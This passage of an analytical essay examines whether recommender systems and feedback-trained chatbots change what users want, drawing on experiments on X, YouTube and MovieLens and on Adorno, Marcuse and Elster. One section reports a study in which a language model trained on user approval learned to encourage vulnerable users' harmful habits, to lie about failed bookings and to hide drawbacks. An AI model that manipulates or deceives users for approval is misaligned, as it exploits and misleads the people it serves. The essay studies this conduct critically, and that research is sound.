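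The hidden variable in the simulation is also only the chance of a click. Kasirzadeh and Evans use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably, but people might click on more left-wing articles because the right irritates them, without changing their political opinions or what they would choose to read on reflection. Calling the simulated users' change in behaviour a preference shift is therefore a further assumption.

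The simulated users also cannot leave, whereas real people might quit a feed that annoys them for a quarter of every session. In the made-up example, suppose that each right-wing article multiplies the rate by 1.1 but also gives the user a 6 percent chance of closing the app for good. The detour then brings in about 11.8 clicks, slightly fewer than the 12 from showing left-wing articles throughout. Real users might also ignore some recommendations to protect their existing opinions, as simulated users do in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*.

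Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the learned policy with a crude alternative that picks sources at random for the first ten articles and then sticks with whichever source has the best record of clicks. This alternative earned a similar reward. They find this worrying because training repeatedly led to the tampering policy even though another policy did about as well. The result could equally be reassuring, since a company that gave up tampering would apparently lose little.

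Neither conclusion is safe, because the crude policy polarises people too. About a third of the articles it picks at random come from the side that a left-wing or right-wing user opposes. In the made-up example, three such articles, each multiplying the rate by 1.1, would lift it from 40 to about 53 percent. This polarisation is accidental, but it still produces extra clicks. Measuring how many clicks tampering adds would require comparing the learned policy with one that never shows users the other side's articles once it has identified which side they are on.

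### What the second definition counts

The second definition also counts changes that people welcome as tampering. A music service might play a listener a little difficult jazz every week, because listeners who persist come to love it and then listen for hours. The service would not do this if its recommendations had no effect on taste, so by this definition it exploits user tampering, even if the listener is delighted. So does a service that spaces out a favourite song so that the listener doesn't get tired of it, because it would have no reason to hold the song back if hearing it had no effect on how much people liked it. This service is preserving a preference, which hardly anyone would call tampering.

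*Constructive Alignment* (2026) treats preference change as natural and warns mainly about large or rapid changes driven by a system, especially if they leave the person worse off. It proposes limiting how far a system may shift someone's preferences, both in total and in any single step. These limits would allow the jazz lover's lessons if they were slow enough, but they would also allow a feed that made someone bitter at the same pace. Judging which person is worse off therefore requires a separate standard.

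The definition can also apply to a system that never plans ahead. Suppose a promotion has shown the gardening fan five football clips, and the fan now watches six minutes of every football clip, compared with three minutes of a gardening clip. A myopic feed will then show football. If clips had no effect on taste, the same training would produce a feed that showed this user gardening. Because the two policies differ, the myopic feed counts as exploiting user tampering, although it has only responded to a change that has already happened. Kasirzadeh and Evans could avoid this by leaving past influence in place and asking what the policy would recommend if only its future recommendations had no effect on taste.

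### Chat models trained on approval

Companies can also train chat models on their users' reactions, with a thumbs-up in place of a click. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) did this with simulated users and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about a temptation such as drug use. Even when only 2 percent of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users from cues in their background and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data helped in some settings but backfired in others. When users asked for help with a booking that failed, the model lied about the outcome after ordinary training and talked users out of booking after filtered training.

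Much of this flatters existing wishes, since the tempted users already wanted encouragement. The case closest to user tampering involved users unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, because users who went ahead had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. Williams and colleagues built that good experience into the set-up, which they call unrealistic. When they trained over as many as ten steps instead of one or two, harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. They blame unstable training, but the result does not support the idea that a longer horizon makes manipulation worse.

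Meta has trained chat models on the reactions of real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a live test in which the most heavily optimised version received 28 percent more heart reactions than the ordinary one, with the largest gains in role-play, relationship support and companionship. It also used the word "bye" about four times as often, because people tend to give hearts at the end of a conversation. This looks like the pursuit of an immediate reward, since a system that planned for long-term use would have little reason to encourage users to leave. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to long-term selection. The team improved Meta's social chatbots over 15 versions and tested new ones for a week at a time, and seven of the eight versions tested after launch raised engagement. They decided against training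 directly on predicted user reactions, partly because those predictions favoured flattery. Neither team measured whether users' preferences had changed. A flattering answer is also weak evidence that a model has learned to seek approval, because *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models also defer too readily to other sources quoted in a conversation, often more than to the user.

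## Whether recommenders in use change what people want

Simulated users change their preferences because their designers programmed them to. Studies of real users look more contradictory than they are, because some measured exposure, some measured behaviour, and others measured opinions or tastes. A measured change in any of these would not prove user tampering.

The best evidence about feeds concerns political opinions, which are not quite the same as preferences. Someone who comes to think badly of a foreign president has changed a belief and may still want the same videos and policies. But people choose partly based on their beliefs, and someone who makes immigration their top priority has changed how they rank things a government could do.

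### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X users could choose between a "For you" feed, which an algorithm selected and ordered, and a "Following" feed, which showed posts only from accounts they followed, newest first. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on the two feeds without the company's help. They recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov, assigned each person at random to one of the feeds, and paid them $2.50 to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people, and about 85 percent of them said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

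Before the experiment, 76 percent of the participants used the algorithmic feed and 24 percent used the chronological one. Random assignment switched the algorithm off for about half of the first group and on for about half of the second. The table gives the results in percent.

| | Stayed on chronological | Switched to algorithmic | Stayed on algorithmic | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
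| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8 | 82.1 | 80.5 | 78.9 |
| Shared Republican priorities | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Called investigations of Trump unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Expressed anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

Switching the algorithm on made people 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans stress, such as inflation, immigration and crime. It also moved them 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95 percent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21) on an index that combined all the questions about policy and current events. A shift of that size would take a person from the median to about the 55th percentile.

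Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect. The estimate on the same index was 0.017, again in a conservative direction, and it was precise enough to rule out a reversal close to 0.12. Neither switching the algorithm on nor switching it off affected which party people identified with, or their affective polarisation (how much more warmly they feel towards their own party than towards the other). In a statement from the University of St. Gallen, *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026), the researchers call the difference between switching on and switching off "very surprising at first". They suggest that party identity may take longer to change than opinions on current issues.

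Their explanation for the asymmetry starts with the content of the two feeds. Several hundred participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed. Conservative posts made up 17.1 percent of the algorithmic feed and 14.6 percent of the chronological one. Political activists wrote 27.3 percent of posts in the algorithmic feed and 21.5 percent in the chronological one, while news organisations wrote 11.3 percent and 26.7 percent respectively. People who had the algorithm switched on then began to follow more conservative activists.

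Gauthier and colleagues also compared participants' chronological feeds at the end of the experiment, including those of people who had been using the algorithmic feed. The share of posts by conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for people whose algorithm had been switched on than for people who had never left the chronological feed. That feed shows only accounts the user follows, so the difference must come from the accounts people chose to follow. They would still follow those accounts if they later switched the algorithm off. Only 599 people supplied feed data at the end, so this evidence is more limited than the survey results.

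This mechanism affects how to interpret an earlier and larger study. During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta moved some Facebook and Instagram users from an algorithmic feed to a chronological one. People used the platforms less, but the researchers detected no effect on their polarisation or political attitudes. This result is as consistent with the algorithm never having influenced anyone's politics as it is with the algorithm having influenced people years earlier, if they still followed the accounts it had introduced them to. Removing the algorithmic feed would not undo that earlier influence.

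The Meta study therefore can't rule out a lasting effect, but the X experiment doesn't show that Facebook's algorithm had one. To find out, researchers would have to switch the algorithm on for Facebook users who hadn't been using it, and by 2020 such users were hard to find.

Even on X, the asymmetry has another possible explanation, because people had picked their original feeds themselves. Those on the chronological feed were slightly older, better educated and more likely to use X for hard news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the two groups to match on such characteristics and got similar results. But they accept that the groups may differ in unmeasured ways, such as their desire for control, and that people who like to choose their own sources might react differently to an algorithmic feed.

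The table is at least consistent with a lasting effect. After seven weeks, people new to the algorithmic feed gave much the same answers as people who had been on it all along, and only those who had stayed on the chronological feed answered differently. A better test would be to switch the algorithm on for a random group of chronological users, switch it off after seven weeks, and survey them several months later. This would compare people who had all originally chosen the same feed.

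The effect also seems to depend on what people already thought. Republicans and independents account for most of it, while Democrats' views hardly changed. Gauthier and colleagues warn, however, that the sample is too small to compare the groups reliably. If the pattern is real, the algorithm mostly moved people who were already open to the message.

The changes in issue priorities come close to a change in what people want, since participants ranked policy areas against each other. The newly followed accounts are harder to interpret. Following an account is a choice, but people can only choose from accounts they have come across. A user who has always liked combative political commentary might follow an activist after first seeing them in the feed.

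Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, ran a field experiment on MovieLens, a film recommendation site. They randomised which films the site recommended to each user and asked users what they expected of films they had not seen. Recommendations increased viewing by more than exposure alone could explain. They did so by changing people's beliefs about the films, especially the films they had been most unsure about. A recommender can therefore lead someone to watch and enjoy a new film without changing their tastes.

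### Twenty-three minutes of YouTube and a week of angrier posts

Other experiments have changed what people watch with little effect on their opinions. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a copy of YouTube's interface and filled it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In three of their four experiments, participants watched a starting video and then chose each further video from four recommendations, up to five videos in total. Some participants got two recommendations from each side of the issue, while others got three that agreed with the video they had just watched and one that disagreed.

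The slanted recommendations clearly affected viewing. The share of liberal videos chosen fell by 12 percentage points among conservatives, about as much as if they had picked at random from the videos offered, and rose by 6 points among liberals. But attitudes to the policy, on a scale from 0 to 1, barely changed. The only significant effects were shifts of 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among moderates who started with a conservative video, both in the same minimum-wage experiment. The three experiments were large enough to detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04 reliably.

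In the fourth experiment, participants watched a fixed series of videos that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level. Liu and colleagues built the increasingly extreme series themselves because YouTube's actual recommendations did not get more extreme as people followed them. Across all four experiments, with 8,883 participants, they found no consistent evidence that slanted or increasingly extreme recommendations polarise people in the short term.

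The average session lasted 23 minutes, which is long for an experiment on persuasion. Liu and colleagues reviewed a decade of comparable studies in the same journal and found a median exposure of 101 seconds. But 23 minutes is still short compared with years of daily use, and such an experiment could miss the gradual influence that Adorno described as "steady drops". A single session also gives people no time to build a list of accounts that will shape what they see later, which is how Gauthier and colleagues think X's effect persists. However, Liu and colleagues also cite a longer experiment with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users, in which nudges led people to watch more balanced news but had no detectable effect on their attitudes.

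In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed how people felt about the other party in a week. Their paper, which *Science* published in 2025, describes a browser extension that reordered the algorithmic feeds of 1,256 X users in the summer of 2024. A language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged any post that expressed at least four. The extension pushed flagged posts far down the feed for some users and added more of them for others.

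On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer flagged posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than a control group, and people who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each effect to about three years of the long-term change in American partisan feeling. Most participants noticed no effect on their experience of X. The final survey came the day after the experiment, so the results do not show how long the change lasted. Surveys inside the feed also found changes in anger and sadness, but these were no longer significant in the final survey.

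These results are compatible with Gauthier and colleagues' finding that X's own algorithm did not change affective polarisation. X designed that algorithm for its own purposes, and it changes the whole mix of posts and adds a good deal of entertainment. Piccardi and colleagues changed only the posts they had most reason to think would make people hostile. They showed that a feed can alter partisan feeling if someone designs it to do so.

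### A reminder to go to bed

A recommender can also change after people respond to something new, which may look like a change in the people. In the spring of 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms ran a campaign to discourage late-night viewing. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers it was time to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised these videos' ranking scores for a random tenth of its users, until one of the videos had appeared in the user's feed.

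The reminders had the opposite effect. According to *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, by Shilei Luo, Song Yao and Dennis Zhang, late-night use during the campaign was 14.75 percent higher in the treated group than in the control group, and total use was 2.18 percent higher. Only about 18 percent of treated users received a reminder. Eight weeks after the campaign ended, the treated group's late-night use was still 3.6 percent higher.

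Luo and colleagues think that the system had underestimated some users' hidden demand for celebrity videos, and that responses to the reminders corrected this. In the following weeks, treated users got more videos about games, anime and sport, which tended to appeal to the same people as celebrity content, and fewer about cars and books. If so, the recommender resembles the producers in the opposing view, who mostly have to discover what audiences already want.

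The campaign may also have made people like the app, or celebrities, more than before. If it had worked as an advertisement for celebrities, users should have become more willing to watch whatever was closest to celebrity content, but they played a larger share of the videos they were offered in almost every category, with no clear link to celebrities. Luo and colleagues attribute this to a better choice of videos within each category. They concede that they can't fully rule out that people became more attached to the platform in general, although viewing of live streams, which the campaign's ranking change did not cover, stayed the same.

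The hidden-demand explanation is plausible, but some details fit it poorly. After the campaign, the share of games in treated users' recommendations was 3.9 percent higher than in the control group's, while the share of celebrity entertainment was only 0.6 percent higher. If the system had mainly learned that people wanted more celebrities, celebrity entertainment would probably have shown the larger increase. To separate discovery from a change of taste, the platform would have had to offer both groups the same videos for a while and check whether treated users still watched more, which would show that something about them had changed.

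Luo and colleagues measured only viewing, so the experiment also doesn't show whether the extra viewing was good for anyone. A person may keep watching even when they want to sleep.

### Rating the same programme differently

A more direct way to test taste is to give people the same item and ask how much they like it. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013) reports three laboratory experiments of this kind, two of which used television programmes. They tested how a recommender's predicted rating affected the rating people gave straight after watching. *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2022) reviews this line of work. When experimenters artificially raise the predicted rating, people rate the item higher after consuming it, and when they lower the prediction, people rate it lower.

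Adomavicius and colleagues call this "preference pollution", because the system treats the distorted ratings as evidence of what people like. Suppose a viewer would have given a programme three stars, but the system predicts four and the viewer, influenced by the prediction, gives three and a half. The system's error appears to be half a star when it was really a whole one. The system then learns from the inflated rating, so its next prediction for a similar programme is likely to be too high as well.

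In these experiments, the system's forecast helps produce the approval that seems to confirm it, which is a small, measured version of a retroactive need. A system judged on accuracy therefore scores better when it influences people toward its predictions. But the experimenters chose the false predictions, so the studies do not show a recommender learning to influence people this way.

The viewer may not have enjoyed the programme more, either. People who are unsure how to rate an experience may use the predicted rating as a starting point, as they might if a friend had suggested one. To show a change of taste, researchers would have to wait until people had forgotten the prediction, then see whether they chose more programmes of the same kind. Many feeds display no predicted rating, so the effect may matter less on a video app than on a site that shows stars.

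Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, looked for preference change over a much longer period, in Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018. He was testing a theory, drawn from Shoshana Zuboff's work on surveillance capitalism, that companies make their users more predictable because predictable users are more profitable. If so, he reasoned, it should have become harder over the years for customers to change their tastes.

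In simplified form, his measure, Barrier-to-Exit, starts with a score for each reader in each category, such as thrillers. The score adds up the reader's star ratings in a given period, giving more weight to books that belong more clearly to the category. He counts a reader's preferences as changed when this score goes from unusually high for that reader to unusually low. The barrier is the sum of the scores in between, so a reader who goes on rating thrillers for a long time before dropping them has a high barrier.

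After adjusting for how many books people rated, Rystrøm found that the barrier rose by about 1.8 percent a year, or 43 percent over the two decades. He says this is no "smoking gun". He had no record of what Amazon recommended and no comparable group of readers who bought books without recommendations. The measure also covers only about 50,000 very active users out of roughly 15 million.

The measure exists only for people who changed their preferences, so it would leave out a reader whom Amazon had kept on thrillers permanently. The barrier is also a sum of star ratings, so it would rise if reviewers became more generous over the years. Rystrøm's result is compatible with the theory, but it would probably look much the same if Amazon's recommender had no influence on taste.

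### Whether the change paid

None of these studies shows that a recommender in use changed people's preferences because the change was profitable. On X, switching on the algorithm increased engagement and conservative opinion, but the change in opinion may not have caused the rise in engagement. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed, and popular posts can hold people's attention without changing their minds. The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi, quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), thinks the change in attitudes may be a by-product of ranking posts by engagement. A myopic feed could produce such a by-product as easily as one that plans ahead.

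Piccardi and colleagues measured engagement while they were changing people's feelings, and found no significant difference in time spent, reposts or likes. The repost rate rose from 0.52 to 1.07 percent when they added hostile posts, but this large increase could easily be due to chance. Even a reliable increase might only mean that people repost hostile posts when they see them. It would not show whether people who had grown colder towards the other party used X more after returning to their ordinary feed, which is the relevant question.

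The closest thing to a documented case comes from advertising. In *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), Google's Henning Hohnhold, Deirdre O'Brien and Diane Tang studied ads blindness and sightedness, which they defined as changes in users' inherent propensity to click on or interact with ads. Users who had seen or clicked on poor ads became less likely to click on later ads, and users who had seen good ads became more likely to. The researchers built a model that predicted these slow changes from short-term measurements.

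Showing more ads brought in more money at first and less later, as people learned to ignore them. In *Focus on the Long-term*, a 2022 blog post about the paper, Greg Linden says that Google halved advertising on mobile devices as a result. Google had measured a change that its own system caused in users, calculated how it affected revenue, and redesigned the system accordingly.

People at Google made this decision and no algorithm had learned to make it, so it is not user tampering. It may not be a preference shift either, because a user who stops clicking on ads after several disappointments has learned something about the ads and may want the same products as before. But the case shows that a large company can measure lasting changes in its users and act on them for profit, which critics often have to assume. It also runs against Adorno's view that the industry gained when its audience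 became less discriminating, since Google lost money when it taught its users that ads were not worth looking at.

### What would show it

An experiment on user tampering would have to vary whether the recommender gains from changing its users, while keeping everything else as similar as possible. For example, a video platform could randomly assign each user to one of three feeds for several months.

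1. The engineers train one feed only on the user's immediate response.
2. They train another on engagement over the whole period.
3. They train the last on engagement over the whole period too, but calculate the reward as if the user's preferences had stayed as they were.

Comparing the second feed with the third approximates the counterfactual in Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition. Each feed would need its own model, trained only on its own users. Otherwise, what the system learned from one group would affect the other groups' feeds, a problem that Luo and colleagues acknowledge in their experiment.

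Everyone would choose from the same menu of clips at the start and end of the study, and the feeds would play no part in selecting those clips. Short previews would make people less likely to reject a topic merely because they knew nothing about it. The researchers would also have to follow up with people who had left, so that they did not mistake departures for changes in taste. Finally, all users would spend some weeks on an identical feed, to show whether people whose choices had changed actually watched more.

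In a hypothetical experiment, 30 percent of users choose football over gardening at the start. After three months, the figure is 32 percent on the feed trained for immediate responses, 45 percent on the ordinary long-term feed and 33 percent on the long-term feed that gains nothing from changing people. If the new football fans also watched more on the identical feed, that would be strong evidence of tampering. If the figure were 45 percent on both long-term feeds, the feeds would have changed people's tastes, but the gain from doing so would not be the reason.

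A company could check its existing records for signs of tampering before running anything so elaborate. It could find recommendations that its own model predicted would do badly, like the first five football clips, and see whether they went mainly to people whose tastes later moved in a profitable direction. Recommenders also show unpromising items to learn about users, but this is just as useful with people whose tastes never change, so a difference between the two groups would be suspicious.

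Much of what a full experiment would need already exists. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, say that most of their method is not specific to advertising and could help study long-term changes in how people visit a website. Collis, in *The consumer welfare effects of online ads*, writes that platforms such as Facebook run thousands of experiments a day and keep a holdout group that sees none of the changes being tested. The platforms use this group to measure the cumulative effect of the changes over a longer period. Collis used a Facebook holdout group to study the effects of advertising over nine years.

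A platform could ask its holdout group and its ordinary users to choose from the same menu once or twice a year. Comparing their choices over time would show whether changes to the feed had altered people's preferences as well as their use of the app. The comparison would not isolate the effect of having a recommender rather than none, because the holdout group would still be using one.

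## What people would have wanted otherwise

A holdout group can show that people choose differently under two versions of a feed. Calling a preference manufactured also implies that the person would have wanted something else without the influence, which is a causal claim, and usually that this other preference deserves more respect, which is a value judgement. The definition of user tampering requires neither, but a critic who thinks the new football fan has lost something has to explain what the fan would have liked otherwise and why that matters.

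### Life without the cinema

In the 1944 chapter, the baseline is the need that might have resisted central control if the industry had not suppressed it. Nobody can observe a need that never appears, so it has to be inferred. Adorno and Horkheimer suggest a way to do this in passing, when they imagine most cinemas and radio stations closing down. They expect that consumers "would probably not lose so very much". In their view, people feel obliged to use these institutions because they exist, and few would feel any great urge to if they were gone. Some of what people got from a cinema had little to do with films. A housewife could sit for a few hours with nobody watching, and the unemployed could keep warm in winter and cool in summer.

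We could test this prediction in a town whose only cinema burned down, but it fits awkwardly with the idea of a manufactured need. If years of filmgoing had given people a lasting desire for films, they should miss them badly, at least for a while. If they would hardly notice, the desire depended on having a cinema nearby, much as the drinkers' thirst depended on the salted snacks. Adorno and Horkheimer could reply that people go because everyone else goes, so the pressure to go would disappear along with the cinemas. That is plausible, but it means the industry had changed what people did more than what they preferred.

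The prediction also concerns only what people could do without. Adorno and Horkheimer's example of what they might have had instead is Germany before fascism, where the state and the cities protected universities, theatres, orchestras and museums from the market, as princes had done before them. They think this protection left artists and thinkers some independence. That may be true, but concertgoers in Frankfurt also learned to like what somebody chose to play them. As Hayek pointed out, people learn nearly all their wants from others, so the German example only shows wants shaped by a different influence.

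### Marcuse's tribunal

Herbert Marcuse, a former colleague of Horkheimer's at the institute, accepts in *One-Dimensional Man* (1964) that no unshaped person exists to serve as a baseline, because society has always conditioned human needs beyond the biological level. He still distinguishes true needs from false ones, which particular social interests impose on individuals in order to repress them, and which perpetuate toil, aggressiveness, misery and injustice. People may greatly enjoy satisfying false needs, a condition he calls "euphoria in unhappiness". In his view, false needs include most of the prevailing needs to relax, have fun and consume as advertisements suggest. He holds that only the vital needs, for food, clothing and lodging at the attainable level of culture, have an unqualified claim to satisfaction.

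This definition combines a need's origin with its effects, but the origin doesn't determine the effects. A road-safety campaign gives drivers a want they didn't have before, and it saves lives. A man can learn to enjoy bullying his family without any company's help. If a want that comes from outside is acceptable when its effects are good, then its acceptability depends mostly on those effects and less on what the person would have wanted otherwise.

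Marcuse does offer a standard for judging effects, which is the best development of all individuals that the available resources allow. This helps somewhat with hunger and working hours, since one can calculate how much food and labour a society has, but much less with deciding whether someone should spend the evening on gardening or football.

Marcuse then asks who could decide: "What tribunal can possibly claim the authority of decision?" He answers that individuals must decide for themselves, but that their answer does not count as their own while others indoctrinate and manipulate them. He also calls any tribunal that decided for them reprehensible. So nobody can give an authoritative verdict at present, yet Marcuse has already judged most of people's needs for fun to be false. He recognises part of this problem, since he says that people must become conscious of their servitude to free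 themselves, and that the satisfactions they have come to regard as their own make this harder.

Marcuse also considers the objection that he overrates the media, and that people left to themselves would feel the same needs. He replies that conditioning began long before radio and television, which reached people already prepared for them. If so, closing the cinemas would not reveal what people really want. The reply protects the theory from the most obvious test, but it also weakens the case against the culture industry, because on this account the industry mostly worked on people whom others had already formed.

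### The fox and the larger menu

The social theorist Jon Elster proposed a baseline that doesn't require a free society. *The Market and the Forum* (Elster, 1986) uses the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fable illustrates adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting what they want to what they can get. The baseline is what the fox would want if he could reach the grapes. A listener who says she dislikes string quartets may have adapted in the same way if her radio station never plays any, and a researcher could test this by giving her a second station that does.

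In *Sour Grapes*, Elster criticizes the view that a good arrangement is one that satisfies people's preferences. On that view, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm, because he thinks they are sour. Elster argues that if preferences could adapt to anything, whatever we did would satisfy them, so we could not use satisfaction to decide what to do. Much the same is true of a feed that its owners judge by engagement. The more easily users adapt to the feed, the less its owners can learn from a high score about whether it was right to show them those items.

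But offering people a larger menu reveals only one kind of influence. Elster lists others, including conformity, the urge to be different, an obsession with novelty and an unreasonable resistance to it. He says preferences formed in these ways lack autonomy, but admits that he can't describe autonomous preferences in positive terms. He can say only that irrelevant causes have not shaped them, which he calls "a singularly unhelpful explanation".

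In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Colburn (2011) objects that this makes Elster's account circular. Elster needs to know what autonomy is to say which influences undermine it, but he defines autonomy as whatever remains after removing those influences. He also has no clear way to distinguish the fox from someone he approves of, who knows she will never afford a car and deliberately cultivates a love of walking. The difference can't simply be that her change was conscious, because people also become hungry and sleepy without deciding to, and nobody thinks eating and sleeping threaten their autonomy as a result.

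Colburn himself answers that adaptive preferences depend on covert influence, meaning that the person is necessarily unaware of what explains her preference. The fox could hardly go on believing that the grapes are sour if he knew he believed it only because they are out of reach. This gives a fairly clear test for feeds. If the football fan could learn exactly how the feed had won her over and remain a fan, the influence was not covert in this sense, even if she had never noticed it. But a viewer who watches because she thinks everyone else does might lose interest if she learned that the view counts were fake.

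Asking people what they would like to want is a risky way to settle these cases. Colburn cites an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, in which a woman brought up to obey her husband doesn't want to wash the dishes but wishes she had no such disobedient desires. Her upbringing may have shaped that wish more than it shaped her reluctance.

Elster also tentatively proposed a formal test of autonomy. When the options open to people change, they should not reverse a definite preference between any two of them. Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, shows that the test conflicts with Elster's own verdict on the Industrial Revolution. Elster compares life before industry, industrial society as it turned out, and a fairer industrial society that nobody achieved. People now preferred the fairer society to the one they had, so he thinks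 they had become more autonomous and weren't merely adapting to what was available. But in his example they also reversed their preference between life before industry and industrial society as it turned out, which the test forbids.

Mongin's more basic worry is that the example assigns people who lived before the Industrial Revolution a preference about industrial society, as if they had foreseen it. The same problem arises with any sufficiently new product. A researcher can ask what a viewer in 1995 wanted from television, but there may be no fact about how much that viewer would have liked an endless feed of short videos. Mongin points out that ordinary utilitarianism needs less information, since it can compare how well people's lives before and after satisfied the preferences they had at each time. A long-horizon recommender does something similar when it adds up engagement, which is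 how it can score well by changing people.

### Estimating a baseline from choices

In 2022, Carroll and colleagues tried to estimate, before a recommender was released, how it would change its users. They started with records of what a system showed people and what those people picked. A neural network estimated each user's next preferences from their history, and a fixed rule used those preferences to predict which item the user would choose from the next list. They trained the network until the predictions matched the recorded choices. To test a new recommender, they simulated a user's choice from the list it presented, added that choice to the history and repeated the process.

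Everything depends on the fixed rule. For an item $x$, a list $s$ and preferences $u$, the rule is

$$P(\text{choose } x) \propto P(x \text{ in } s)\, e^{\beta x^T u}.$$

The first factor on the right is how common the item is in the list, $x^T u$ is its value to the user, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the user picks what they value. If two equally common items have values of 1 and 0, a user with $\beta=1$ picks the better one about 73 percent of the time, and a user with $\beta=4$ about 98 percent. If the rule is wrong, the network may mistake careless clicking for a weak preference. Carroll and colleagues found that a wrong rule also made the network worse at predicting choices, so a company would have some sign that the rule was wrong.

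To decide which changes in preferences were acceptable, they then named two "safe" courses for preferences to follow and treated large departures from them as suspect, without defining which changes would be good. In one, the user keeps the initial preferences. In the other, the "natural" shift, preferences change as they would with a recommender that picks items at random. To measure a departure, they take the items a user chose under the new recommender and ask how much the same user would have valued them with the safe preferences. The penalised version of training gives equal weight to the items' value under current, initial and natural preferences.

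They tested this on simulated users whose true preferences they knew. Like Elster's fox, these users form expectations about what the feed will offer and move towards preferences that will be easier to satisfy. The researchers also made $\beta$ peak at 1 in one region of preferences and at 4 in another, so a feed could gain by making its users more predictable. The table shows the average total value of the items users chose, measured by each set of preferences.

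| Preferences used as the judge | Myopic | Long-horizon | Myopic with penalty | Long-horizon with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Natural | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

Long-horizon training raised engagement from 5.71 to 7.49. But judged by users' initial preferences, the value of their choices fell from 1.99 to −0.08, so they ended up choosing things that would have been worth nothing to them at the start. The myopic feed moved users in the same direction, but less strongly.

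With the penalty, the long-horizon feed scored 6.21 by users' initial preferences but only 5.28 by their current ones. Engagement fell by about 30 percent, to below that of the ordinary myopic feed, though Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight. Few companies would accept such a loss voluntarily. Users' preferences still changed, since otherwise the two scores would be equal. Carroll and colleagues don't want a system that simply keeps preferences fixed, which is one reason they combine several standards.

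A real company could not look up its users' true preferences. When the researchers relied on the network's estimates instead, they still ranked the penalised feed above the unpenalised one, but the estimates overrated the unpenalised feed. Its score on natural preferences was estimated at 2.05 but was actually −1.09. An auditor with only the estimates would have known which feed was better but not how bad the worse one was. Carroll and colleagues also say that they chose a set-up that rewards manipulation, and that this need not be true of real platforms.

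### Is a random feed natural?

Carroll and colleagues' ideal case of natural preference change is a person who can see and process all the available content and fully controls how their preferences develop. Nobody can collect data on such a person, so the researchers use random lists instead, which at least remove the recommender's influence over what appears. But random lists are far from the ideal, because someone who sees a few thousand random clips out of several billion knows hardly more about the whole than someone with an ordinary feed.

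A random feed also depends on what it draws from. If nine clips in ten are about football because football clips are cheap to make, a random feed will be nine-tenths football, and a user who becomes a fan by watching it counts as having changed "naturally". In the simulation, users' preferences under the random feed stayed fairly spread out but drifted towards the region opposite the one the trained feeds pushed them towards. Some of the gap between the trained feeds and the baseline therefore comes from the random feed's own effect on preferences.

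The choice of baseline can easily determine how much a platform appears to have changed people's preferences. Suppose 30 percent of a group prefer football at the start of a year. At the end, the share is 45 percent among those on the platform's usual feed, 40 percent among those on a random feed and 25 percent among those without the app. The usual feed has raised the share by 15 points compared with the start, 5 compared with the random feed and 20 compared with no app. All three figures are correct. An engineer who can change only the ranking needs to know the 5-point difference, which measures what the ranking adds. A parent deciding whether to allow the app at all should care more about the 20-point difference.

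*Constructive Alignment*, which also measures preference change against a baseline policy, accepts that the right baseline depends on a person's culture and stage of development. Initial preferences may be a reasonable standard for a fifty-year-old man over a month, but not for a twelve-year-old girl over five years, because she would outgrow most of them with any feed or none. A random feed avoids this problem and is a useful experimental control, but there is no particular reason to think it shows how a girl should grow up, so the word "natural" overstates what it can establish.

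### Bob before and after

Better data would not remove the difficulty. Carroll and colleagues made this point in 2024 with a model in which the designers know everything about how a person's preferences can change. The person has a different reward function for each state of mind, which includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, so they may rate the same action by the system differently at different times. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have.

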